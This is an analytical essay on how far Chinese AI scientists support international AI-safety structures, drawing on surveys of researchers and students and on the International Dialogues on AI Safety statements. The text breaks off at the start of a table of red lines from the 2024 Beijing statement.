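# Chinese scientists' support for international structures to keep advanced AI safe

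## Who the scientists are, and what they could be supporting

Chinese companies and laboratories build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 some senior Chinese researchers have joined Western colleagues in calling for international arrangements to keep such systems safe. It is harder to establish how many other researchers in China share this view, and how far their support goes. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that it had been unclear for most of the preceding five years whether Chinese scientists or policymakers worried about extreme risks from AI. By 2024 it saw growing signs of concern in research papers, public statements and government documents.

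Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems now in development and their successors, which many writers call "frontier" AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are further off. AGI would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed the best people in nearly every field. Some of the feared harms come from misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of weapons, and others from loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

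National rules give only limited protection against either danger. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI products cross borders, so a country with strict rules is still affected by systems developed elsewhere. Open-weight models are a clear example, because once their developers publish the trained parameters, anyone can run or change the model and nobody can recall it.

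Incentives are also a problem. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare safety to a stable climate: one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can exclude those who didn't pay. Each state or company can therefore leave the cost to others, so total investment ends up too low. Blomquist and colleagues allow that a great power with enough at stake might pay for safety alone, because it would benefit whatever others did, but several great powers acting separately could still contribute to a race.

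### The people and where they work

"Chinese scientists" means researchers at universities, institutes and companies in mainland China. People of Chinese origin who work abroad are a separate group, but a quick count of names can mix the two. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023, and each meeting ends in a signed statement. For example, the signatories whom IDAIS lists with names in Chinese characters include a doctoral student at ETH Zurich and a fellow of the London Institute.

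Tsinghua University in Beijing is the centre of this small community. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as China's preeminent university for science and engineering, with old ties to foreign universities and close ones to policymakers. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, heads its College of AI and helped to convene the first IDAIS meeting. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

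Fu Ying also works at Tsinghua, but she is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, not a scientist. Her centre there has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. Her views help in understanding the people around the scientists, but a count of scientists should leave her out.

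Yang Yaodong leads a research group at Peking University on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at the same university, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre whose founding chairman was Zhang Hongjiang. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on a United Nations (UN) advisory body on AI. Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own strategy for limiting extreme risks, together with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety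 in China* that Zhou and Xue both spoke at a 2026 safety forum in Shanghai.

Chinese AI companies have ties to these scientists and their statements. Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua and chief scientist of the developer Zhipu AI. The head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed an IDAIS statement in 2024, as did Zhipu's chief executive. These signatures do not show what the companies themselves want. Chan observes in *China is scared of AI* that founders of Chinese AI companies do not generally warn that AI threatens human existence, and that the companies think rapid self-improvement by AI is still a long way off.

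The scientists are also hard to separate from the state. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that in 2021 published norms requiring AI to always stay under human control. Since February 2025, several of these people have also shared a platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The network presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, but its exact relation to the government is unclear.

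The Chinese government wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The government also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A scientist may agree with both policies or with neither.

### Six steps, from a shared report to a binding limit

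An international structure is any lasting arrangement between countries on AI safety. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that such structures could perform. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) collects precedents from nuclear safety, climate, health, trade and transport. Zeng Yi led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The proposals, excluding arrangements meant to spread the technology, fall into six steps, ordered by how much each requires of a state.

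| Step | What a state takes on | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared scientific assessment | It lends experts to a common report and stays free to ignore the findings. | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research for governments. |
| 2. Joint safety research | It contributes money, staff and perhaps access to its models. | European states do particle physics together at the laboratory CERN. |
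| 3. Incident channels and information sharing | It tells other states about its own accidents and dangerous discoveries. | A convention obliges states to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that could affect their neighbours. |
| 4. Common standards and red lines | It adapts its rules to shared ones and forgoes certain systems altogether. | The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common technical standards for air transport. |
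| 5. Verification by an outside body | It lets outsiders check what its laboratories do. | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states keep their promises on nuclear material. |
| 6. Binding limits on development | It accepts a legal ceiling on what it may build, or how fast. | The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding targets for greenhouse gas emissions. |

Shared assessment already exists for AI. The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin both had advisory roles in its 2025 edition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has followed. The UN has also set up a scientific panel. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for the UN panel to cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks, so that more countries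 take part. A seat on such a panel is therefore weak evidence of worry about extreme risks. China has two experts on the UN panel, and AI Safety in China describes their profiles as oriented toward industrial uses and capacity-building.

Joint research may be harder and riskier than it looks. Researchers need access to the leading models, which Ho and colleagues expect to be hard to get. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes systems more capable, so a state that shares it may strengthen a rival. A government might well find an emergency telephone line easier to accept than a joint laboratory, so the order of steps 2 and 3 is debatable. There is movement between governments on incident channels. Yicai Global's opinion piece *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) reports that China and the United States have turned their AI talks into a standing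 mechanism, and names crisis communication among the subjects where cooperation matters most.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to have, such as copying itself without permission. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The two are often mentioned together, but states can agree on a prohibition without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectorate.

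Many writers want an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the common objections: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the atomic bomb. Ho and colleagues also thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, but they did not rule it out because rival powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

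A treaty that sets a binding limit on computing power would also need a procedure for lowering it, because a fixed limit would permit more capable systems every year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer could reach today's level four years from now for a hundredth of the cost.

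Actual proposals usually span more than one step. The World Internet Conference report recommends a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, to coordinate, set standards, share warnings and exercise some oversight authority, while conventions would gradually add obligations for member states. This extends from step 3 into step 5, although "oversight" may or may not include inspecting laboratories. It is fairest to place such a text at the highest step its wording clearly reaches.

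### What "support" can mean

A professor in Beijing who signs a letter on the dangers of AI may not support global regulation, even if a newspaper reports that she does. She may agree only that a risk exists, or she may want domestic rules, which her government can make without other countries' agreement. She may favour international cooperation in general, as most people do when it commits them to nothing. Or she may support a specific international body with defined powers, such as an agency that can send inspectors into a company's data centre.

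A scientist can hold one of these views without holding another. Someone who fears loss of control may still trust domestic regulators more than foreign inspectors, or expect the other side to cheat. Someone who hardly fears it may welcome cooperation for other reasons, such as access to technology and a voice in setting standards. Singer and colleagues suspect a similar motive in the Chinese government, which they think backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. A scientist who favors cooperation in general may have reached only step 1. Support for a named body with powers is the only firm evidence that someone is on step 5 or 6. The choice of body also matters, because a supporter of a UN agency might reject inspections under a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

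The word "safety" is also ambiguous. The Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and in official use it includes the security of the political order. Singer and colleagues explain that the safety evaluations required by China's 2023 regulation on generative AI focus mainly on politically sensitive output. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A Chinese researcher who calls for stronger safety rules may be thinking of runaway systems, fraud or censorship, and a translation can hide which one is meant.

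### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the only evidence of what researchers think if they have never signed or said anything in public. A good survey can separate the four meanings of support by asking about each one separately. Its value depends on who answered, how the questions were worded in Chinese, and whether respondents believed their answers were anonymous.

Signed statements, especially those from IDAIS, have the opposite strengths. The names are public and the wording is often specific enough to place on the scale. But organisers choose whom to invite, and a text that thirty people agree on may go further than some of them would have gone alone and less far than others wanted. Longer joint documents are an even less reliable guide to each contributor's views. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, state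 that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. The contributors to the World Internet Conference report include people who only commented on it, and AI Safety in China notes that a government body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, organises the conference.

Individual scientists' speeches, interviews and articles give reasons for their views, unlike signatures, and can show whether they say the same thing to Chinese and foreign audiences. But these sources come from a handful of eminent people. Singer and colleagues call the CnAISDA group's position a minority one within Chinese AI policy, so its prominence abroad is a poor guide to its influence in China. Politics also affects what people say in public, and the China Media Project stresses that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. Repeating an official formula about UN leadership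 is therefore weak evidence of what a scientist privately believes, while calling for inspectors or binding limits that no official has endorsed is stronger evidence. Silence could equally reflect caution or disagreement.

Institutions take time and money to build, so they are harder to dismiss as talk. They also need official permission, which makes them evidence about the state as well as their founders. Some have few resources of their own. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Companies' conduct can be compared directly with their promises. At and after the 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers from several countries, a few of them Chinese, pledged to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. AI Frontiers found compliance uneven worldwide, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge.

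## Surveys of Chinese AI researchers and students

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within a week Zeng Yi and three colleagues had surveyed 566 people in China about the letter. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), published by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports that 90.81% of respondents supported a mandatory framework for the ethics, safety and governance of large AI models. This figure has been widely cited. Time (2023) presented it as a finding about the Chinese public, but the sample cannot support that claim.

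### The pause survey of April 2023

Zeng founded the Center, a research organisation in Beijing, and ran the survey with an ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They used an anonymous online questionnaire, so the respondents were people who saw the link and chose to answer. The respondents came from most Chinese provinces and from fields as different as neuroscience and the humanities. They probably knew the subject better than most people did that spring, since 92% had heard of "giant AI models" and 85% had at least tried a product that used one.

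Respondents were divided on the pause. In total, 33.04% were in favour, made up of 27.39% who supported the letter's proposal and 5.65% who wanted to go further and halt all research on large models for six months. Another 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% answered that it would have no effect.

The last group's answers are hard to interpret as evidence about support for international structures. Some respondents wrote that stopping was unrealistic, and one dismissed the call as a show. Such respondents may dislike the idea of a pause, or they may like it but doubt that rivals would comply, in which case outside verification could change their minds. Zeng's team did not ask which view they held. The answers are also first reactions from the spring of 2023, and developers passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago.

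Respondents who worked on large models were slightly less favourable. Just over 24% of them supported the letter's pause and 45.71% opposed it, while 81.43% supported the mandatory framework. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence describes the 45.71% both as the share of opponents who worked on large models and as the share of large-model workers who were opponents. Only the second description fits the numbers, because no whole number of the survey's 173 opponents comes to 45.71%, while 32 out of 70 is 45.71% and 57 out of 70 is 81.43%. The large-model group was therefore probably 70 people, and it may have included both university researchers and company engineers.

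Zeng's team got a very different result when it asked whether people supported an "ethics, safety, and governance framework being mandatory" for every large model "used in social services". Among large-model workers, 81.43% said yes, as did 93.22% of other AI professionals and every respondent from psychology and cognitive science. Even among opponents of a pause, 82.66% agreed. The team concluded that most Chinese practitioners see such a framework, rather than a pause, as the way to deal with the risks.

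That reading is reasonable, but the question doesn't mention international rules. It doesn't specify who would write the framework, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A regulator in Beijing could satisfy everyone who said yes. The question also covers only models in use, while much of the worry about loss of control concerns models still inside a laboratory. Few people will oppose ethics and safety when the question mentions no trade-off, so the 13 large-model workers who withheld their support are almost more interesting than the 57 who gave it.

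The free comments did little to fill the gap, although respondents could raise any subject. Supporters of a pause wrote about loss of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. Others asked for legal standards and stronger supervision. International competition hardly came up. The Center reports that 0.15% of participants saw large models as dangerous because they are a tool of competition between nations. That figure must be wrong, since 0.15% of 566 is less than one person, but the view was evidently rare. Most respondents were optimistic, with 86% expecting large models to have a positive effect on society.

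### Should anyone build strong AI?

Zeng had put a more basic question to a larger group two years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports on 1,032 valid answers collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021. The survey used "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence, and gave respondents definitions of each.

Zeng and Sun put 13 questions on a public survey platform and shared the link in friends' groups and personal feeds on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. AI scholars made up 14.15% of the sample and people in AI research and development 14.73%, together about 298 people. The largest group, 38.47%, worked outside science. Zeng and Sun also invited 63 experts with fellowships or similar honours through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three professional societies. This group is small, but it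 is the closest any of these surveys comes to a poll of senior Chinese AI scientists.

Most respondents thought that strong AI should be developed (77.13% of the whole sample and 79.03% of the honoured experts). Most also thought that it would pose an existential risk to humanity (68.41% and 72.13%). Respondents outside the AI field were more convinced of the danger than those in it. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on development, although 63.64% of them (35 of only about 55 people) still favoured it.

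Since 77% of respondents wanted strong AI and 68% thought it threatened human existence, at least 45% must have given both answers. The obvious explanation is that they expected large benefits and manageable dangers, and their comments support this. They hoped for higher productivity and relief from dangerous work, and the risk they named most often was uncontrollability. A Chinese researcher who calls AI an existential risk may still want it built, so we can infer little from that view alone about support for international structures.

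Zeng and Sun report that 89.08% of participants expected strong AI to arrive eventually, whether by a specific date or "after 2120", while the rest thought it would never come. The most popular answer was 2050. But Zeng and Sun's list of key findings is confusing on this point, and later writers took it to mean that around 90% of Chinese respondents expected strong AI only after 2120. The result is not evidence that Chinese researchers think the danger is a century away.

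The experts expected slow progress in the near term. Asked what level of animal intelligence an autonomous AI system could reach before 2030, 20.97% answered a fruit fly at most and 16.13% a rat. Only 4.84% (three people) thought it could reach the human level. Experts who expected so little progress by 2030 had no pressing reason to want inspectors in data centres. Many of them would surely answer differently now, so the survey is best read as a record of what they believed in 2021.

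Zeng and Sun did not ask about international arrangements in their survey. They call on all countries not to use strong AI for violence or as a means for the strong to bully the weak, but this is their own recommendation, not a survey finding. Both surveys also came from the circle of a man who argues publicly for international cooperation. This is no reason to suspect the figures, but it may have affected who received the survey link.

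### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The most detailed evidence comes from a poll of 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, Tsinghua and Peking University. Corvino and Li ran the poll from 18 to 20 April 2024 and reported the results in *Survey* (2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. They used each university's "Treehole" forum, which only its current students can enter, and checked internet addresses to exclude outsiders and repeat answers. Participants received a random payment of between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) through WeChat. The summary lists 510 students from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University, but the percentages in the note on methods reverse these numbers.

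About 60% of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li believe is close to the real proportion. Students of any subject could take part, so the sample includes future lawyers and historians as well as future AI researchers. The main results were as follows.

| Statement or proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35.16% | 43.29% | 21% |
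| "AI will do more good than harm for society" | 80% | 7.49% | 12.46% |
| "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" | 85.3% | 6.03% | 8.65% |
| "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 25.68% | 60.7% | 13.62% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32% | 63.71% | 18.97% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.59% | 17.51% |

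Two of these figures are wrong in the summary, apparently because their first digits are missing. Support for regulation appears as "31 percent" and the belief that safety needs cooperation as "7 percent."

Regulation had the clearest majority, with 85.3% of students in agreement. The statement names the Chinese government as the regulator, so agreement shows support only for domestic rules. Corvino and Li did not ask the same students whether the government should regulate other areas, such as biotechnology or online games, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement reflects concern about AI rather than general approval of state supervision.

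The item on cooperation with the United States bears most directly on international structures. Corvino and Li interpret the 60.7% as students who believe that AI will not be developed safely unless the two countries cooperate. That is the natural reading, but a student could also reject the statement because she expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do. Even on the natural reading, she has said only that some kind of cooperation is necessary, which is not enough to place her on any of the six steps.

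The question's wording makes the result more credible. People who answer surveys carelessly tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, but here respondents had to disagree to favor cooperation.

A more serious problem is that some students may have given the politically safe answer, which Corvino and Li say they found hard to control for. They point out that the items on regulation and cooperation were the only two with political implications, and that the majority gave the answer the government prefers on both. The answers were anonymous in the published data, but students had provided their WeChat IDs to get paid.

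Only one question in these surveys asked Chinese respondents about a worldwide limit on AI development. It proposed a six-month pause, which about a third of the students supported. If states made such a pause binding, it would belong on the sixth and most demanding step. The true share of supporters could be somewhat higher, since students had reason to be cautious here too. The Chinese leadership treats AI as one of the technologies its modernisation plans depend on. But Corvino and Li did not say who would enforce the pause, and a student may support six months in the abstract without accepting foreign inspectors.

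Students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when Corvino and Li asked them to rank the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy, which received 26.64%.

The contrast with Zeng and Sun is even sharper. In their 2021 sample, 68.41% saw an existential risk, compared with 17.32% of students in 2024. But the two surveys asked different questions. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI, which they defined to include superintelligence, poses an existential risk. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". A person can believe that strong AI poses a risk without being worried about it, and half of the students were not convinced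 that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. The samples also differed. Because the effects of wording, sample and date cannot be separated, the gap does not show that concern fell sharply in three years.

### Polls of the wider public

Public opinion polls show more optimism about AI in China than in the West. Corvino and Li cite an Ipsos survey, published in January 2022, in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This was the highest share in any country polled, compared with 35% in the United States. Americans were also much more open to pausing AI development than the Chinese students were. In a 2023 YouGov poll, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording, though that poll took place soon after the open letter appeared, and the students answered a year later.

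It is unclear how solid the difference is. The ChinAI newsletter issue *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* warns against sweeping claims of an enthusiasm gap, and notes that 20% of Chinese respondents in the 2019 World Risk Poll answered "don't know" to the question about AI. It also cites a four-country study in which only 17% of Chinese respondents accepted private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans.

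We can learn little about scientists from these polls, but one American poll is a useful example of wording. In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked American voters whether the United States and China should agree to ban AI in drone warfare, and 59% were in favour and 20% against. The Chinese students were not asked about anything as specific as this agreement between two named countries.

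### Chinese respondents in international surveys

International surveys of AI researchers could in principle do better, because they often start from a proper list of people. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to 3,030 researchers who had had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 524 (17%) responded in September and October 2019. It asked them to imagine that various bodies, including international organisations, were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate how far they trusted each to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

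In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers as a whole gave the UN a trust score of 1.74, the European Union 1.98 and an intergovernmental research organisation like CERN 2.08. They trusted national governments much less. In a separate poll, the American public gave the UN 1.06. Zhang and colleagues also grouped the researchers' answers by the country where respondents earned their first degree.

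| Rated body | First degree in China: mean trust (answers) | First degree in the US: mean trust (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 1.85 (19) | 1.73 (22) |
| European Union | 2.06 (16) | 1.64 (25) |
| Research organisation like CERN | 2.09 (12) | 2.13 (25) |
| Chinese government | 1.30 (14) | 0.14 (27) |
| US government | 1.00 (19) | 1.08 (23) |

Respondents with Chinese first degrees trusted the UN and a CERN-like body about as much as those with American first degrees did. They also trusted the UN more than their home government. But each respondent rated only five bodies, picked at random from a long list, so few people in each group rated any one body. The Chinese-degree group's average score for the UN was 1.85, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true average could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.2. Where someone answered "don't know", Zhang and colleagues filled in the overall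 average, a common practice that makes small groups look more like everyone else than they are.

Most of these people were not Chinese scientists in the sense used here. Many graduates of Chinese universities had moved to American laboratories, so a first degree from a Chinese university does not indicate where someone works. Zhang and colleagues asked only people who did most of their research in the United States or China about the two countries' militaries, and only ten of the 126 answers came from researchers in China. The scores are therefore mainly evidence about the views of Chinese researchers abroad at least six years ago.

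Respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to deal with certain problems over the next ten years. The need to "develop treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons" scored 2.57 among 25 respondents with Chinese first degrees and 2.41 among 38 with American ones, a gap too small to mean anything. Both groups' support for such treaties is encouraging, but a ban on certain weapons would not limit the development of general-purpose AI. Reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China scored 2.26 among respondents with Chinese first degrees, 1.90 among those with American ones and 1.59 among those with European ones.

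The AI Impacts project has run larger surveys, with thousands of authors from the same kind of conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents saw a more than 10% chance that progress in AI would end in catastrophe. This figure is worldwide, so it can't be used to measure opinion in China unless someone separates out the answers of people who work there. It does show that worry about catastrophe is widespread in the field to which Chinese researchers belong.

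Field's own survey is much smaller. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them conference authors, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Zeng and Sun found similarly mixed views among Chinese respondents who wanted strong AI and feared it, so those views don't need a specifically Chinese explanation. Answers to Field's survey also varied widely by occupation. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A survey's result therefore depends heavily on how many safety specialists it includes, in China as elsewhere.

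The most recent data come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. It assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

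Some Chinese experts contributed to the study, whose co-authors include two people at Tsinghua and three at Concordia AI. But only 17 of the 211 panellists who gave a region were in Asia, which includes Korea, Japan, India and Singapore as well as China. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they knew the subject, so some risks had as few as 34 raters, about three of whom would be in Asia if its overall 8% share held. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through an existing database, personal referrals and volunteers favoured people who already worried about AI. They did not ask which remedies would work, so the panel did not choose between national rules and a treaty.

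### What the sample sizes allow

If a survey had drawn its respondents at random, its margin of error at the usual 95% level would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving a particular answer and *n* is the number of answers. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, where it equals 0.98/√*n*. With 17 answers, that is about 24 percentage points. If half of the Asian panellists in the Delphi study had asked for a global treaty, the true share among comparable experts could have been anything from roughly a quarter to three quarters. With the 1,028 students, the margin is about 3 points.

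Neither figure corrects for non-random sampling, which is the larger worry for the student poll. If 20% of all students at the two universities worry about AI, and they are twice as likely as other students to open a survey about its risks, the worried students would be counted double relative to the rest. The survey would then find 40 worried students out of 120, or 33%. Surveying more students would reduce random error but leave this bias in place. The poll could also understate worry if the small payment attracted students with no interest in the subject. Nobody knows which effect was stronger on the Treehole forums.

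| Survey | Answers collected | Total answers | AI researchers and developers in mainland China among them | Margin for the total, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | very few | 4 points |
| Zeng and Sun | May–July 2021 | 1,032 | about 298 | 3 points |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | to 4 April 2023 | 566 | about 70 on large models, and others in AI | 4 points |
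| Corvino and Li | 18–20 April 2024 | 1,028 | students only | 3 points |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | some of the 17 known to be in Asia | 6 points |

The margins of error for the relevant groups are wider than those in the last column. They are about 6 points for 298 people and about 12 for 70 people, so the 81.43% of large-model workers who wanted a mandatory framework were clearly a majority, but the difference between them and the other AI professionals might be due to chance. The surveys' dates are also a limitation, because all those with a substantial number of respondents in China are from April 2024 or earlier, and the only later one has hardly any.

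### The question these surveys left out

None of the surveys described here directly asked researchers in China whether they would support an international AI body or a treaty. The closest questions, on trust in the UN and on a worldwide pause, went mostly to researchers abroad and to students. This lack of data is not evidence that researchers in China would oppose such a body.

A fairly small survey could fill this gap. About 385 responses from a random sample would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and conference papers would provide a workable list of researchers with addresses in mainland China to sample from. The survey would have to specify a body, its powers and what China would give up, and cover each of the six steps separately.

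Getting honest answers would be harder. Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment for sensitive subjects. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the average is 2.0 in the first half and 2.4 in the second, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed her view. This method needs several times as many respondents as a direct question for the same margin of error, and China may not have enough researchers working on the most advanced AI systems.

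## The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed statements calling for an international AI body with defined powers. They signed them at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which held five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026. The surveys did not ask researchers in China whether they want such a body.

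### How the meetings work

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, where Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The first press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists CHAI, the research organisation FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now organises the series. IDAIS says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

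The Forum usually hosts its meetings with a local institution. In Venice the partner was the Berggruen Institute, and in London it was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Shanghai meeting had two Chinese partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory is state-backed and would probably not have hosted foreign scientists for four days of talks on loss of control if the authorities had objected, so its involvement is modest evidence of official tolerance.

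Participants write the statement during the meeting. The Venice meeting is the best described. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, participants spent the first half of the event on the text and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. No published account explains who wrote a first draft or which sentences drew objections.

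IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day of the Beijing meeting, and officials and technology executives at the other meeting in China, in Shanghai. It does not name the officials. It says those in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but this is the organisers' own account, and the officials' polite response did not commit anyone to anything.

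Participants do not always sign the statements. Zhou was a prominent participant in Shanghai and his laboratory was a host, but he is not listed as a signatory, though two of his researchers did sign.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, dates it to 18–20 October. The organisers published the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

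Most of the requests concern domestic law. The 19 signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine the developers of frontier models. During training and again before release, developers would also have to convince regulators that their most advanced systems would not cross "clear red lines". If a system did cross one, every copy would have to be shut down immediately. The signatories didn't say what the lines should be, and it is hard to see how the shutdown rule could work for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall its copies.

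The international requests are softer. The signatories said countries should create "an international coordination process for advanced AI" and cooperate to keep the ability to shut systems down. They also called for a global network of institutions for safety research and governance. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The signatories clearly supported step 2, joint research. Their request for cooperation on shutdown points towards step 4, but they did not ask every country to adopt the same red lines.

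The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement is mostly stronger than the English, so Chinese participants were not signing a strong text for foreigners and showing a weaker one at home. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese verb form means that it will. In English, developers should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like a licence. The Chinese is weaker in one place, where "global public good", a term from economics, becomes a phrase closer to "common interest".

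In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese scientists had called for an international regulatory body in a statement. The date suggests that this was the Ditchley statement, and the newspaper most likely described its "coordination process" in stronger terms. Neither language version of the Ditchley statement asks for an international regulator, and the only regulators it mentions are national. The Beijing statement is closer to the newspaper's description, but it appeared four months later, and the newspaper covered it in a separate report, which Today in the Markets seems to have reprinted. Because the wording doesn't match, it is not certain which text the November report described. Either way, the Ditchley statement is not evidence that its Chinese signatories wanted an international regulator in 2023.

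### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting produced a list of red lines, which the Ditchley meeting had not done. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 24 people proposed five prohibitions as a way for countries to coordinate. They called the list incomplete and said later meetings would add to it.

| Red line | What it forbids | What a regulator would have to settle |
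|---|---|---|
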